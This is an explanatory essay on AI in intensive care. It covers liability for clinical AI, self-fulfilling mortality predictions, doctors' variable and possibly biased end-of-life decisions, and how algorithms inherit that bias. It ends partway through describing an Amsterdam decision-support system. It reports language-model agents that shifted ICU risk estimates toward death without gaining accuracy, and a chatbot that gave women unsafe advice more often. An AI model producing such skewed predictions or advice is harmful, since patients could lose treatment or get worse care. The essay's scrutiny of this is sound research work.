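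In October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, published a framework that divides responsibility among doctors, developers and health systems and criticises vendors' indemnification clauses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). In November it called for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. AI companies would have to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Hospitals, insurers and vendors would be responsible for harmful errors if they had required doctors to use a particular product.

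The AMA has a reasonable case, because a doctor may be unable to check whether an AI worked from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and often did not choose the software. Hospitals, however, generally want developers and vendors to monitor the systems. AdvaMed, which represents device manufacturers, opposes any monitoring after sale that would add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Both positions concern regulation rather than the liability shield, but they suggest that neither hospitals nor manufacturers are eager to take on the liability doctors would give up. If the developer also had a licence like the one in Alabama, an injured patient might have nobody to sue.

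A shield could also make doctors more reluctant to disagree with an algorithm. It would protect those who followed bad advice, which lowers f, but not those who rejected good advice, because the AI would not have caused the injury in those cases. Legislators would have to extend the shield to cover them. With the figures for the brain bleed, halving f to 0.25 would raise the doctor's threshold from 0.59 to 0.729/0.979 = 0.74, and reducing f to zero would make following the algorithm the safer choice however wrong it seemed. Much would depend on how courts read the words "as intended". Most decision support is meant to inform a doctor's judgement, so a court might find that a doctor who accepted its output without thinking had not used it as intended. A law could also protect reasonable overrides directly.

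Holm and colleagues propose a more radical solution, no-fault compensation, in which a public scheme pays injured patients without establishing who was to blame. New Zealand has had such a scheme since 1974. Patients there cannot sue for damages, but they can claim compensation if they show that their injury was not a necessary part or ordinary consequence of the treatment. Under a no-fault scheme, doctors would face the same legal risk whether they followed an algorithm or overrode it. Critics object that such schemes cost more and deter careless treatment less, and New Zealand's costs rose after it stopped requiring proof of medical error in 2005. A no-fault scheme would also not change protocols or managers' targets.

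## How predictions of death can make themselves come true

Suppose software estimates that a woman in septic shock has a 94 per cent chance of dying. The intensivist tells her daughter, they agree to stop the ventilator and vasopressors, and the woman dies within hours. The prediction is then counted as correct, although nobody can know whether she would have survived with continued treatment.

A self-fulfilling prediction changes treatment in a way that makes the predicted outcome more likely. Doctors' forecasts can have the same effect, but an algorithm may make the same mistake about thousands of patients, and its developers may train the next version on those patients' outcomes.

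### How the loop works

*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) describes how this happens to patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. A test indicates that a patient will not recover, the doctors and family withdraw life-sustaining treatment, and the patient dies. Researchers record a poor outcome, as predicted, whether the patient would have died anyway or would have recovered with continued treatment. Clinicians can tell when a prediction was too hopeful, because treatment continues and the patient fails to improve. They therefore regularly meet people who survived with terrible brain damage, but never see the recoveries that would have happened if treatment had continued. Mertens and colleagues think this could make clinicians increasingly pessimistic.

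A simple formula gives the size of the distortion. Let m be the mortality if all patients continue treatment, and let doctors withdraw treatment from a share w, all of whom die. If those patients are no sicker than the rest, then

observed mortality = w + (1 − w)m

If 70 per cent of patients would die even with continued treatment (m = 0.70), and treatment is withdrawn from 80 per cent (w = 0.80), all of whom then die, observed mortality is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.94. Only six in every 100 patients survive, although 30 could have. A model that predicted 94 per cent mortality would look accurate, while one that correctly predicted 70 per cent mortality with continued treatment would appear to greatly overestimate survival.

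In practice, doctors tend to withdraw treatment from the sickest patients, many of whom would have died anyway, but the records don't show how many. With continued treatment, mortality could have been anywhere from 14 per cent, if none of the 80 would have died, to the same 94 per cent, if all of them would have.

The next model is trained on records that include deaths after doctors withdrew treatment. Suppose doctors always withdraw treatment from a share of patients equal to the mortality the current model predicts, and all of those patients die. If the first model correctly predicts that 70 per cent would die even with treatment, observed mortality becomes 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 91 per cent. A second model trained on those records predicts 91 per cent, and mortality rises to 97 per cent. No real unit follows such a rule, but the example shows that even a perfectly accurate model can start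 the loop.

Developers can train a model without patients whose doctors withdrew treatment, as Komorowski's team did with the AI Clinician. The remaining patients are mostly those whom doctors considered more likely to survive, so a mortality model trained on them may underestimate the risk of death for patients like those left out.

Clinicians' judgements are just as hard to check. In *Outcomes of ICU patients with and without perceptions of excessive care*, Benoit, van der Zee and colleagues (2021) studied intensive care units in Europe and the US where staff recorded daily whether each patient's treatment had become excessive. When at least two clinicians thought so, the patient had a 7.3 per cent chance of being alive at home with a good quality of life a year later, compared with 45.4 per cent for other patients. The staff probably recognised many patients who would do badly. But they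 also helped decide whose treatment to limit, so their pessimism may have caused part of the gap.

Some AI systems may overestimate the risk of death even before their predictions affect treatment. *AI swarms overestimate ICU mortality risk* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study in which groups of language-model agents revised their estimates of intensive care patients' risk of death. Of the 761 revisions that switched a prediction between survival and death, 757 switched it to death, with no clear gain in accuracy. The study could detect this bias because it used old records, so the predictions could not affect what happened to the patients. If a unit limited treatment because of such predictions, some patients who would otherwise have survived could die, and their deaths would make the predictions look correct.

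### Why a harmful model can look accurate

Hospitals that monitor a model usually check whether its predictions remain accurate. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that a model can pass this check while harming patients. They analyse a simple case with two groups of patients. The hospital used to treat everyone or no one, and now uses a model to choose which group to treat. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises once it guides treatment, and harmful if a group of patients does worse than before.

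A treatment may help both patients with a better outlook and those with a worse one. If a hospital that used to treat everyone starts using a model to reserve the treatment for the first group, the model is both self-fulfilling and harmful, however accurate it was on past patients.

An invented example with two groups of 100 intensive care patients shows how this happens:

| | Everyone treated | Only the better-outlook group treated |
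|---|---|---|
| Survivors, better outlook | 70 | 70 |
| Survivors, worse outlook | 40 | 0 |
| Total deaths | 90 | 130 |
| The model's AUROC | 0.65 | 0.88 |

Forty more patients die because treatment is withdrawn, and the model now looks much better at telling survivors from non-survivors. It already gave one group of patients a higher risk of death, and withdrawing their treatment has widened the difference in death rates between the two groups.

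Van Amsterdam and colleagues imagine a cancer centre that stops giving palliative radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumours because a model correctly predicts that they will die sooner. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds it from the patients who would benefit most.

A check on calibration would catch the problem in the table. A model is calibrated if, for example, 60 per cent of the patients to whom it gives a 60 per cent risk die. In the second group, the model predicted 60 deaths, but 100 patients died. If the developers update the model to fit the new data, however, it will predict that everyone in this group will die. Stable calibration isn't reassuring either, because van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after its introduction has either left treatment unchanged or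 changed it only where treatment makes no difference.

A model's accuracy can also fall because the model is helping. If a sepsis alert leads doctors to save patients who would otherwise have died, more of the patients it flags as high-risk survive, and its AUROC may drop. A hospital that looked only at accuracy might then switch off a useful alert.

Real intensive care units are more complicated than the situation in the proof, since doctors withdrew treatment from some patients long before they had any model. The proof's definition of harm is also narrow when applied to survival, because a patient who would have refused months on a ventilator may not be worse off for dying sooner. The proof therefore shows that the accuracy of mortality models in use is no evidence that they are harmless, but it doesn't show that they are harming patients.

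### Prognosis after cardiac arrest

The best evidence on self-fulfilling predictions comes from patients who remain in a coma after cardiac arrest. Most of the tests doctors use to predict their recovery don't involve AI, although researchers are training machine-learning models on results from some of them. Among patients who survive the first days, most deaths follow a decision to withdraw treatment because the patient's brain is expected to recover poorly.

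Nolan, Sandroni and colleagues (2025), in *European Resuscitation Council and European Society of Intensive Care Medicine Guidelines 2025*, tell doctors to wait at least 72 hours after the heart restarts before drawing conclusions, and to rule out other causes of unresponsiveness, such as lingering sedatives. A poor outcome is then likely if the patient has at least two of these signs:

- no pupil or corneal reflexes at 72 hours or later
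- no response in the cortex on either side when a nerve at the wrist is stimulated
- a severely abnormal electroencephalogram (EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity) after the first 24 hours
- a high blood level of neuron-specific enolase, a protein that damaged nerve cells release
- continuous jerking of the whole body within the first 72 hours
- extensive damage on a brain scan

The guideline asks doctors to discuss withdrawal separately from this prognosis and to consider the patient's age, other illnesses and preferences.

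Doctors often act on less evidence. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* reports that a German hospital limited treatment early in about a third of patients whose prognosis was still indeterminate. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) found that at a US centre, a quarter of treatment withdrawals for a poor neurological prognosis came within 37 hours, and half came within 76 hours. Yet a quarter of the patients who recovered took more than 91 hours to wake.

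Of 2,391 patients at that centre, 620 (26 per cent) regained consciousness and left hospital alive. Another 1,431 died, and it is uncertain whether they could have recovered. Of these, 867 died after treatment was withdrawn because of a poor neurological prognosis, and 564 died from organ failure or another cardiac arrest. If all 1,431 had recovered, 86 per cent of patients would have had a good outcome.

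To narrow this range, Elmer and colleagues had three or four experts review each death and estimate the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital if treatment had continued. At least one expert put the chance at 1 per cent or more in 64 per cent of cases, but all of them did so in only 16 per cent. At a threshold of 10 per cent, these figures fell to 14 per cent and about 1 per cent.

The 64 per cent is less alarming than it sounds. If each of those 913 patients had exactly a 1 per cent chance of recovery, about nine would have recovered. But the experts can't settle how many would have recovered, because they knew that the patients had died and had themselves learned to judge prognosis largely without seeing what continued treatment would have achieved.

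Hospitals that rarely withdraw treatment can provide better evidence. In *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (2026), Goetze, Rémi and colleagues followed 101 German patients who were still in a coma after three days and whose doctors did not withdraw treatment in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome (from no symptoms to moderate disability), 25 were alive with severe disability, and 43 had died.

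Sixteen patients had at least two unfavourable test results within 14 days, and none of them had a good outcome. In the first week, one of the 15 patients with two or more unfavourable results later recovered, and that patient's results were favourable again by the second week. Goetze and colleagues point to larger studies in South Korea and Italy, done in settings where treatment was rarely or never withdrawn, which also found no false alarms with any recommended pair of tests. *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* also reports no unexpected late recoveries among patients with poor findings who continued treatment and left hospital unconscious.

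On its own, the German result is less certain than it looks. With only 33 patients who had good outcomes, a test with a true false-alarm rate of 3 per cent would still produce no false alarms more than a third of the time. Goetze and colleagues also excluded 39 patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment early. These patients' test results were at least as bad as those of patients who did poorly with continued treatment, which the team considers evidence that few could have recovered. But the doctors knew the results and may have withdrawn treatment because of them, so the comparison can't independently show that the tests were right.

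Together, the studies suggest that doctors who wait and require two bad results will rarely withdraw treatment from someone who would have recovered well. Withdrawing treatment sooner or on weaker evidence is probably more dangerous.

### When a prediction changes nothing

The loop also depends on someone acting on the prediction, and doctors often don't. In the SUPPORT trial, published in 1995, researchers studied 4,804 seriously ill patients at five US teaching hospitals. For about half of them, doctors received computed estimates of the patient's chances of surviving up to six months, of surviving resuscitation and of being severely disabled. A trained nurse also talked with patients and families about their wishes and told the doctors what they wanted.

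The programme made practically no difference. In both groups, doctors wrote orders not to resuscitate at about the same point, and patients spent about the same time in intensive care, in a coma or on a ventilator before they died. The doctors did not become significantly better at knowing which patients wanted to avoid resuscitation.

Later trials have had mixed results. Cox and colleagues (2019) tested a web-based decision aid for the surrogates of 277 patients on prolonged ventilation. The aid included a personalised estimate of survival but did not bring surrogates and doctors closer to agreement about the patient's chances. Manz and colleagues (2020) sent cancer clinicians lists of patients with a high predicted risk of death, with reminders to talk to these patients about their goals. Such conversations rose from 3.6 to 15.2 per cent of encounters with high-risk patients. In a follow-up,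 fewer patients received cancer drugs shortly before death, but the use of intensive care at the end of life did not change.

A prediction seems to influence care more when it comes with a specific next step. SUPPORT gave doctors a probability and left them to decide what to do with it, whereas poor test results after cardiac arrest usually lead straight to a discussion about withdrawing treatment. A mortality score may therefore be fairly harmless on a dashboard but could change care considerably if a hospital used it to trigger a meeting about ending treatment.

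### What could break the loop

Waiting is the simplest remedy. In Goetze and colleagues' study, absent reflexes in the first week wrongly suggested a poor outcome in 17 per cent of the patients who recovered. The figure was 3 per cent when the team used the last examination within 14 days. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments* mentions documented cases in which doctors delayed withdrawing treatment to allow organ donation and the patient recovered well.

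But waiting takes up intensive care beds and prolongs treatment that may be painful or unwanted. It may also leave more people alive in a condition they would have considered worse than death. Some patients start to breathe unaided while still unconscious, and removing the ventilator then no longer lets them die. The neonatologist and ethicist Dominic Wilkinson has called the period before this happens a "window of opportunity" for withdrawing treatment.

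Requiring several tests to agree reduces false alarms if the tests fail for different reasons. Nolan and colleagues cite a study of 845 patients in which EEGs that local hospitals judged severely abnormal wrongly predicted a poor outcome in 7 per cent of those who recovered. If a second test had the same error rate and its errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 0.5 per cent (0.07²) of such patients. But sedatives can distort both the EEG and the reflexes, so two bad results may have the same cause. In Goetze and colleagues' study, the one false alarm with two unfavourable results involved the EEG and the reflexes.

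Stricter rules also leave more patients without a clear prognosis. Fewer than a quarter of the patients in that study who did poorly had two unfavourable results within 14 days. *Neuroprognostication in unconscious patients after cardiac arrest* estimates that current criteria for good and poor outcomes together leave the prognosis uncertain for 20 to 30 per cent of patients. The tests also need equipment and specialists that many hospitals lack, and experts disagree about which tests to trust. The American Heart Association's *Part 11* accepts neurofilament light chain, another blood marker of nerve damage, as supporting evidence, while the European guideline advises against using it.

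Another option is to keep the person who makes the prediction away from the decision. In the trial protocol *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, a doctor who does not know which treatment the patient received gives a prognosis but no recommendation about withdrawal. Researchers can also hide a new test's results from the treating team, so that the test can't influence the outcome it is meant to predict. Mertens and colleagues cite a review in which only 9 of 73 studies reported doing this. Hiding results may harm patients, though, because an EEG can also reveal treatable seizures.

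The intensivist and the daughter of the woman with pneumonia could agree on a time-limited trial of treatment. They might first decide what would count as improvement, such as needing less vasopressor and less help from the ventilator, then continue full treatment for five days and meet again. This gives the patient a chance to prove the prediction wrong, and spares the daughter an immediate choice between stopping treatment and continuing it indefinitely.

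Chang and colleagues (2021) trained staff at three public hospitals in Los Angeles to offer such trials to patients with advanced illnesses. The median stay in intensive care fell from 8.7 to 7.4 days, while hospital mortality stayed at 58 per cent. The study compared patients treated before the training with those treated after it, so other changes may have contributed, and 209 patients may have been too few to reveal a modest difference in mortality. A trial that is too short would only delay the self-fulfilling prediction by a few days. Computer simulations by Shrime and colleagues (2016) suggested that one to four days may be enough for patients with solid tumours and a poor outlook, but that those with blood cancers or less severe illness need longer.

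None of these measures corrects the data that existing models learned from. Mertens and colleagues recommend training new models on patients whose treatment continued, ideally in countries where withdrawal is uncommon. Such data are scarce, and care in those countries may differ in other ways. Elmer and colleagues note that doctors who expect a patient to die may treat less intensively even where they can't withdraw treatment. Expert panels like theirs could fill some gaps in the data, but reviewing the patients at one centre took 1,032 hours of experts' time. Researchers also can't continue treatment to obtain better data if the patient would not have wanted it.

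Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial to test whether a model helps or harms patients. It would randomly give some clinicians access to the model, then compare outcomes for all patients of clinicians with and without access. This avoids judging the model by its accuracy, but the trial needs many patients and a long time, and developers may have replaced the model before the results arrive. Mortality alone would be the wrong measure, because if more patients died when their doctors could see the predictions, the researchers would still need to know how many of those who died would have wanted to continue treatment.

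## Implicit bias and personal values in doctors' judgement

Whether a patient's treatment continues depends partly on which intensivist is on duty. This is one of the better arguments for giving doctors an algorithm, because an algorithm that receives the same data about two patients gives the same answer for both. But that answer may repeat doctors' prejudices, and consistency is less valuable when the right decision depends on what the patient cares about.

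### Different decisions for similar patients

Invented cases give the clearest evidence that doctors differ, because every doctor judges the same patient. *The Perceived Likelihood of Outcome of Critical Care Patients* describes a 1995 Canadian survey in which intensivists disagreed widely about appropriate treatment. Cook and colleagues gave the survey's 12 scenarios to 1,361 intensive care doctors and nurses, who chose a level of care from comfort only to full treatment. More than half chose the same level in only one scenario.

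Records of real patients also show large differences, at least between units. In *Treatment Limitation and Risk-Adjusted Mortality Benchmarking in 190 Intensive Care Units*, Nyambod, Wagoh and colleagues (2026) analysed 136,236 admissions to US units in 2014 and 2015. They counted orders to limit treatment during the first 24 hours, most of them orders not to resuscitate or intubate. Such orders were 3.58 times as common in the fifth of units that used them most as in the fifth that used them least. After the team balanced the two groups for 12 characteristics, such as age, severity and cancer, the rates were 16.5 and 5.7 per cent, still a ratio of 2.89.

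Those characteristics did not include patients' wishes, and some patients had asked for limits before they arrived. The gap between units was larger for orders made in the first four hours than for later ones, which suggests that some of it arose before the intensivists had done much. But hospitals also differ over decisions that usually come later. In *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-supporting treatment in cervical spinal cord injury*, the median odds ratio between hospitals was 1.48. If a patient moved from one randomly chosen hospital to another where withdrawal was more likely, the odds of withdrawal would typically rise by about half. A patient with a 20 per cent chance of withdrawal at the first hospital would have a 27 per cent chance at the second. Measured features of the patients and hospitals explained only about 6 per cent of the variation.

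Differences between units could reflect local policy more than individual doctors' judgement. *Variability in the pediatric intensivists' threshold for withdrawal/limitation of life support* (Gresiuk and Joffe, 2011) reports a survey of nurses at four Canadian children's intensive care units, who see several intensivists at work in the same place. Of 205 nurses, 74 per cent disagreed that all their intensivists had the same threshold for suggesting that a family limit or withdraw treatment. Most of those who estimated the gap thought that the intensivists' thresholds for a child's chance of survival differed by at least 10 percentage points. If the patient were their own child, 27 per cent said they would not have equal confidence in each intensivist's recommendation. These results are nurses' impressions, and about half of those surveyed replied.

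*The luck of the draw* (Wilkinson and Truog, 2013) lists characteristics of doctors that studies have associated with decisions about life support: age, race, religion, personality and attitude to risk. Patients usually do not choose their intensivist, and do not choose one for any of these characteristics.

*Neurocritical care physicians' doubt about whether to withdraw life-sustaining treatment* argues that part of this variation can reflect doctors' sensitivity to subtle aspects of an illness that nobody can measure. If so, a rule that made every doctor decide alike would lose that sensitivity. But it cannot explain why doctors disagree about a hypothetical patient when they all have the same written details. *Swedish Intensive Care Physicians' Attitudes Towards Withholding or Withdrawing Life-Sustaining Treatment*, a survey about critically ill children, found that intensivists largely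 shared the same principles, above all the child's wishes and best interests. Doctors who share these principles can still disagree about what is best for a particular child.

### Values, inconsistency and bias

Suppose one intensivist suggests withdrawing treatment when the chance of survival falls below 10 per cent, and a colleague does so below 20 per cent. If both give a patient a 15 per cent chance, the first continues treatment and the second suggests stopping. They disagree about how small a chance is worth the burden of treatment, and neither has made a factual mistake. Each could state this value judgement openly and defend it to the family.

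Suppose the second intensivist puts another patient's chance at 18 per cent at the end of a long shift, but would have said 22 per cent after a night's sleep. This inconsistency is random and hard to defend. If the intensivist instead says 22 per cent for most patients with these test results but, for no medical reason, 18 per cent for those who use drugs, the judgement is biased. The bias is implicit if the doctor neither intends nor notices it.

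An algorithm removes random inconsistency from its output, which can improve accuracy. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg built simple statistical models of how clinical psychologists diagnosed patients. Most of the models were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated, because they applied the same person's reasoning consistently. An algorithm removes bias only if its data and goal are unbiased, and it cannot remove the value judgement, because somebody still has to decide whether the threshold should be 10 or 20 per cent.

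Researchers have rarely shown the same intensivist the same case twice, so it is unclear how much of the variation in intensive care is random. Wilson, Rhudy and colleagues (2013), in *Factors that contribute to physician variability in decisions to limit life support*, interviewed 17 intensivists and ten nurses at one centre. The sources of variation they named included workload, competing priorities, shift changes and handoffs, which are unrelated to what a patient needs or wants.

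### Intensivists' own accounts and preferences

Nordenskjöld Syrous, Malmgren and colleagues interviewed 19 specialists from five Swedish units for *Reasons for physician-related variability in end-of-life decision-making in intensive care* (2021). The specialists attributed variation to doctors' personalities and values, and to different readings of what the patient would want. Personality mostly affected how quickly and firmly a doctor reached a decision. Some doctors also avoided decisions because they feared conflict or criticism.

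According to an earlier summary of these interviews by Block and Nordenskjöld Syrous (2020), in *40th International Symposium on Intensive Care & Emergency Medicine*, the specialists said that an outcome one doctor found acceptable for a patient would be unacceptable to another. Less experienced doctors feared that uninvolved colleagues would criticise their prognosis, so some preferred to leave the decision to others. None of the 19 thought their own religious beliefs played any part, although religion is on Wilkinson and Truog's list.

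Several specialists suspected that doctors limited treatment more often for people on the margins of society, especially those who use drugs, though few had seen such prejudice themselves. One tried hard not to treat these patients differently but thought they might receive more limits for "medical factors", such as low quality of life, small physical reserves and poor compliance with aftercare. Only the physical reserves are plainly medical. Rating someone's quality of life as low is a value judgement that the patient may not share, and expecting poor compliance could be a fair prediction or a stereotype. Doctors could hardly tell by introspection which of these had influenced their decision, so interviews are a poor way to detect implicit bias.

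Questionnaires can at least show whether intensivists differ in ways that might affect their judgement. *What's behind the white coat* (Yadav, Josephs and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 20 US intensivists about the care they would want for themselves at the end of life, their optimism, their empathy, their reactions to uncertainty and their fear of death. It also tested for omission bias, a preference for harm caused by doing nothing over harm caused by acting. The intensivists varied considerably on everything except empathy. Most would want comfort-oriented care after a catastrophic illness, and this preference was stronger for brain damage than for physical disability.

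Yadav and colleagues then compared these scores with how accurately the same doctors had predicted six outcomes for real patients about a year earlier. Doctors who wanted more aggressive treatment for themselves had predicted survival more accurately, both in hospital and at six months. These were the only two significant results among 36 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about two (36 × 0.05 = 1.8). The study shows that intensivists have different preferences, but it did not examine how they treated patients, so it does not show that they impose those preferences on them.

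### Implicit bias in critical care

Studies of particular groups of patients have had mixed results. *Treatment Limitation Decisions in Critically Ill Patients With a Malignancy* (Van der Zee, Epker and colleagues, 2020) examined 1,046 unplanned admissions to an intensive care unit in Rotterdam. Doctors wrote new treatment limits for 29.6 per cent of patients with active cancer and 17.6 per cent of those without cancer. After adjustment for age and severity of illness, the odds of a new limit were 1.75 times as high for patients with active cancer. Only two of the 37 limits for cancer patients cited the patient's explicit wishes. The team raise bias as one possible explanation, but advanced cancer is also a legitimate reason to limit treatment, because a patient whose tumour no longer responds to drugs can have much worse prospects than another patient with equally severe organ failure.

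In *Outcomes of ICU patients with and without perceptions of excessive care*, at least two clinicians considered treatment excessive for 20.5 per cent of patients with uncontrolled cancer, but for only 8.1 per cent of those whose cancer was under control, about the same as for patients without cancer (9.1 per cent). Staff seem to have responded more to the state of the disease than to the diagnosis itself, which is evidence against simple prejudice.

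The evidence on women is also inconsistent. *Age-related sex differences in intensive care treatment and outcomes* reports that surveys about whom to admit found no bias against female patients among intensivists. Yet a Swedish study in the thesis *Aspects of decisions to withhold and withdraw life-sustaining treatment in intensive care* found an association between female sex and decisions to withhold or withdraw treatment. Doctors may be more careful when answering a survey than when working on a ward, or the women in the Swedish records may have differed from the men in ways that the study did not measure, including in the treatment they wanted.

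Barnato and colleagues (2011) had 33 hospital doctors treat Black and white actors playing elderly patients with terminal cancer. The doctors made similar decisions about intensive care for both groups, even though they believed Black patients were more likely to want life-prolonging treatment. With so few doctors, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

To measure implicit bias directly, researchers mostly use the Implicit Association Test. As *Gaps in Measuring and Mitigating Implicit Bias in Healthcare* explains, a person sorts words and pictures into categories as fast as possible, and the test compares the response times. Someone who pairs a negative word with a Black face faster than with a white one receives a score indicating a preference for white people.

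Implicit bias scores are related to some clinical judgements. The review *Implicit bias in healthcare professionals* found four studies in which a stronger implicit preference for white people was associated with treatment choices that favoured white patients in hypothetical cases. In three others, Black patients rated their conversations with doctors lower when the doctors had higher scores. But Haider and colleagues (2015) tested 215 doctors, most of them surgeons or surgeons in training, and found no link between scores and clinical decisions after statistical adjustment.

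Scores on the Implicit Association Test are only weakly linked to behaviour across many kinds of behaviour, mostly outside medicine. A meta-analysis by Oswald and colleagues (2013) found an average correlation of about 0.15 between scores on racial versions of the test and discriminatory behaviour, which accounts for about 2 per cent of the differences in behaviour (0.15² = 0.0225). An earlier meta-analysis by the test's developers had found about 0.24, or 6 per cent. The link is weak partly because a person's score can change from one test to the next. *Implicit Racial Bias and Unintentional Harm in Vascular Care* gives the correlation between a person's scores on two occasions as 0.50. Correcting for this would raise the correlation with behaviour only from 0.15 to 0.21 (0.15/√0.50).

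The test's defenders reply that a weak effect can harm many people when it influences thousands of decisions. That is a fair point about a health system, but it does not make the score informative about an individual doctor. A hospital could not use the score to decide which intensivist's judgement to distrust, or when an algorithm should replace that judgement.

### How algorithms take in bias

Past decisions are the most direct source of doctors' bias in algorithms. Vicente and Matute (2023) point out in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* that the records developers use to train medical algorithms usually result from doctors' choices, so an algorithm can learn any systematic error in them. In intensive care this can happen even if every measurement is correct. Suppose half the patients in each of two groups would die with continued treatment, but doctors withdraw it from 30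 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of the other. The formula for observed mortality in the discussion of self-fulfilling predictions gives a death rate of 65 per cent in the first group (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.50) and 55 per cent in the second (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50). A model trained on these deaths will rate the first group as more likely to die, although both were equally ill.

If the first group were people who use drugs, deleting drug use from the data would not solve the problem. The model could still identify many of them from other entries, such as a positive test for hepatitis C.

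Developers can also introduce bias when they choose which outcome to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied an algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. It predicted future costs as a stand-in for medical need. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the algorithm rated the Black patients as healthier. The team calculated that correcting this would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

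Mortality can also hide value judgements, although it looks like a safer choice. The version of the APACHE score that Nyambod and colleagues examined does not account for orders to limit treatment. Deaths were 0.62 times the predicted number among patients with full treatment and 1.87 times the predicted number among those receiving only comfort care. Units that often limited treatment therefore looked worse than they were. When the team accounted for these orders, the ratio of actual to predicted deaths fell from 1.01 to 0.88 in the fifth of units that used them most.

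Faulty measurement is harder to notice, because the doctor and the algorithm may rely on the same wrong number. A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through a finger, and it tends to read too high in people with dark skin. Sjoding and colleagues (2020) compared its readings with blood samples at a Michigan hospital. When the device showed a reassuring 92 to 96 per cent, the true level was below 88 per cent in 11.7 per cent of Black patients' samples and 3.6 per cent of white patients'. An algorithm that uses the reading will underestimate how ill some Black patients are, and a doctor who checks its advice against the monitor will not see the error.

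Errors that make patients look healthier than they are can delay treatment, but severity scores can also make patients look sicker than they are. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many US states planned to use the SOFA score, which adds up points for organ failure, to decide who would get a ventilator in a shortage. The score includes creatinine, a waste product in the blood that is often raised in people with chronic kidney disease, which is more common among Black Americans. Ashana and colleagues (2021) found that the score overestimated Black patients' risk of death, and that such a plan would wrongly have denied about 9 per cent of them the highest priority.

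Chatbots learn from text written by people and can pick up bias without anyone intending it. In *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts*, Auger and Scott (2026) tested GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, on many simulated consultations about headaches. The odds of unsafe advice about how urgently to seek care were 3.2 times as high for women as for men. The model also recommended a head scan for 88 per cent of patients over 70 and 38 per cent of those under 30, but this difference is not clearly bias, because dangerous causes of headache are more common in old age.

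### Bias that outlasts the algorithm

Switching off a biased algorithm may not end its influence. Vicente and Matute tested this in three experiments, the first with 169 psychology students and the other two with about 200 people each, recruited online. Participants looked at images of 2,500 dark and light cells and used the more common colour to decide whether each imaginary patient had a disease. Some also saw an AI's answer, which was wrong for every image with 40 per cent dark and 60 per cent light cells and right for all the others.

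In the second experiment, people with the AI misjudged 35 per cent of these images, compared with 6 per cent for people without it. When everyone then judged more images without the AI, those who had used it still got 18 per cent of the 40/60 images wrong, compared with 5 per cent for the others. In the third experiment, the error rate barely fell after the AI was removed, from 37 per cent to 33 per cent. People who had used the AI also tended to repeat its mistake on images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which they had never seen before.

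Practising alone first did not protect participants from the AI's influence. In the third experiment, those who started without the AI misjudged 7 per cent of the 40/60 images, then 37 per cent once it was switched on. Knowing that the AI made mistakes was not enough either, since about 81 per cent of participants in that experiment had noticed some.

Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. People may need time to return to careful judgement after relying on a machine, or they may have learned a new rule from its answers. The first problem would be temporary. The third experiment fits the second explanation better, because errors did not fall significantly after the AI was gone. However, 40 images are too few to show how long the effect lasts.

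None of the participants were doctors, and they had learned the correct rule only minutes before. An experienced intensivist has years of other evidence to set against an algorithm's errors. A junior doctor who learns to judge prognosis with an algorithm on the screen is more like these participants, and gets little feedback from patients whose treatment has stopped. The bias in the experiment also concerned the colour of cells. Vicente and Matute cite a study by Adam and colleagues that comes closer to social prejudice. Biased recommendations strongly influenced how both experts and laypeople responded to mental health emergencies, and people who received no recommendations showed no bias. Jabbour's team found that hospital clinicians read chest X-rays less accurately when given biased predictions.

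### Advice that did not add bias

An algorithm can also change doctors' decisions without increasing bias. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, showed 50 US doctors a video of a patient with chest pain. Half saw a white man and half saw a Black woman, both speaking the same script. The doctors answered four questions about risk and treatment, received advice from the chatbot GPT-4 and could then change their answers.

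| Patient in the video | Correct before advice | Correct after advice |
|---|---|---|
| White man | 47% | 65% |
| Black woman | 63% | 80% |

Scores rose by about 18 percentage points in both groups. The doctors had scored higher with the Black woman from the start, the opposite of what an earlier study with the same videos had found. Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have taken more care because a researcher was watching, or that physician bias may not be a consistent phenomenon.

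The advice neither widened nor closed the gap between the two patients. With 25 doctors in each group, the experiment could not detect a small change in the gap. It also had no group that answered twice without GPT-4, so some of the improvement may have come from doctors reconsidering their answers. For two of the four questions, every doctor received the same prepared advice, so the experiment provides little evidence about models that give worse advice for some patients, as GPT-5.2 did for women with headaches. The result does suggest that doctors take good advice about as readily for one patient as for the other.

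### The Amsterdam system

A system from Amsterdam predicts whether intensivists would continue or withdraw life-sustaining treatment, whereas the algorithms described so far predict outcomes or recommend treatments. Thoral, de Metz and colleagues built the system and describe it in *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process* (2026).

Intensivists from two hospitals first agreed on 12 criteria they thought mattered: the patient's age, frailty and life expectancy before admission, the course of the illness, the expected further stay, the burden of suffering, five kinds of lasting impairment, and the values of the patient or family. The team then combined different levels of these criteria into 25 invented cases. They invited 75 doctors, and 36 completed the experiment, including 26 intensivists and 10 fellows, who were still training in intensive care.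 For each case, the doctor chose to continue treatment, continue it for a one-week trial, or withdraw it.

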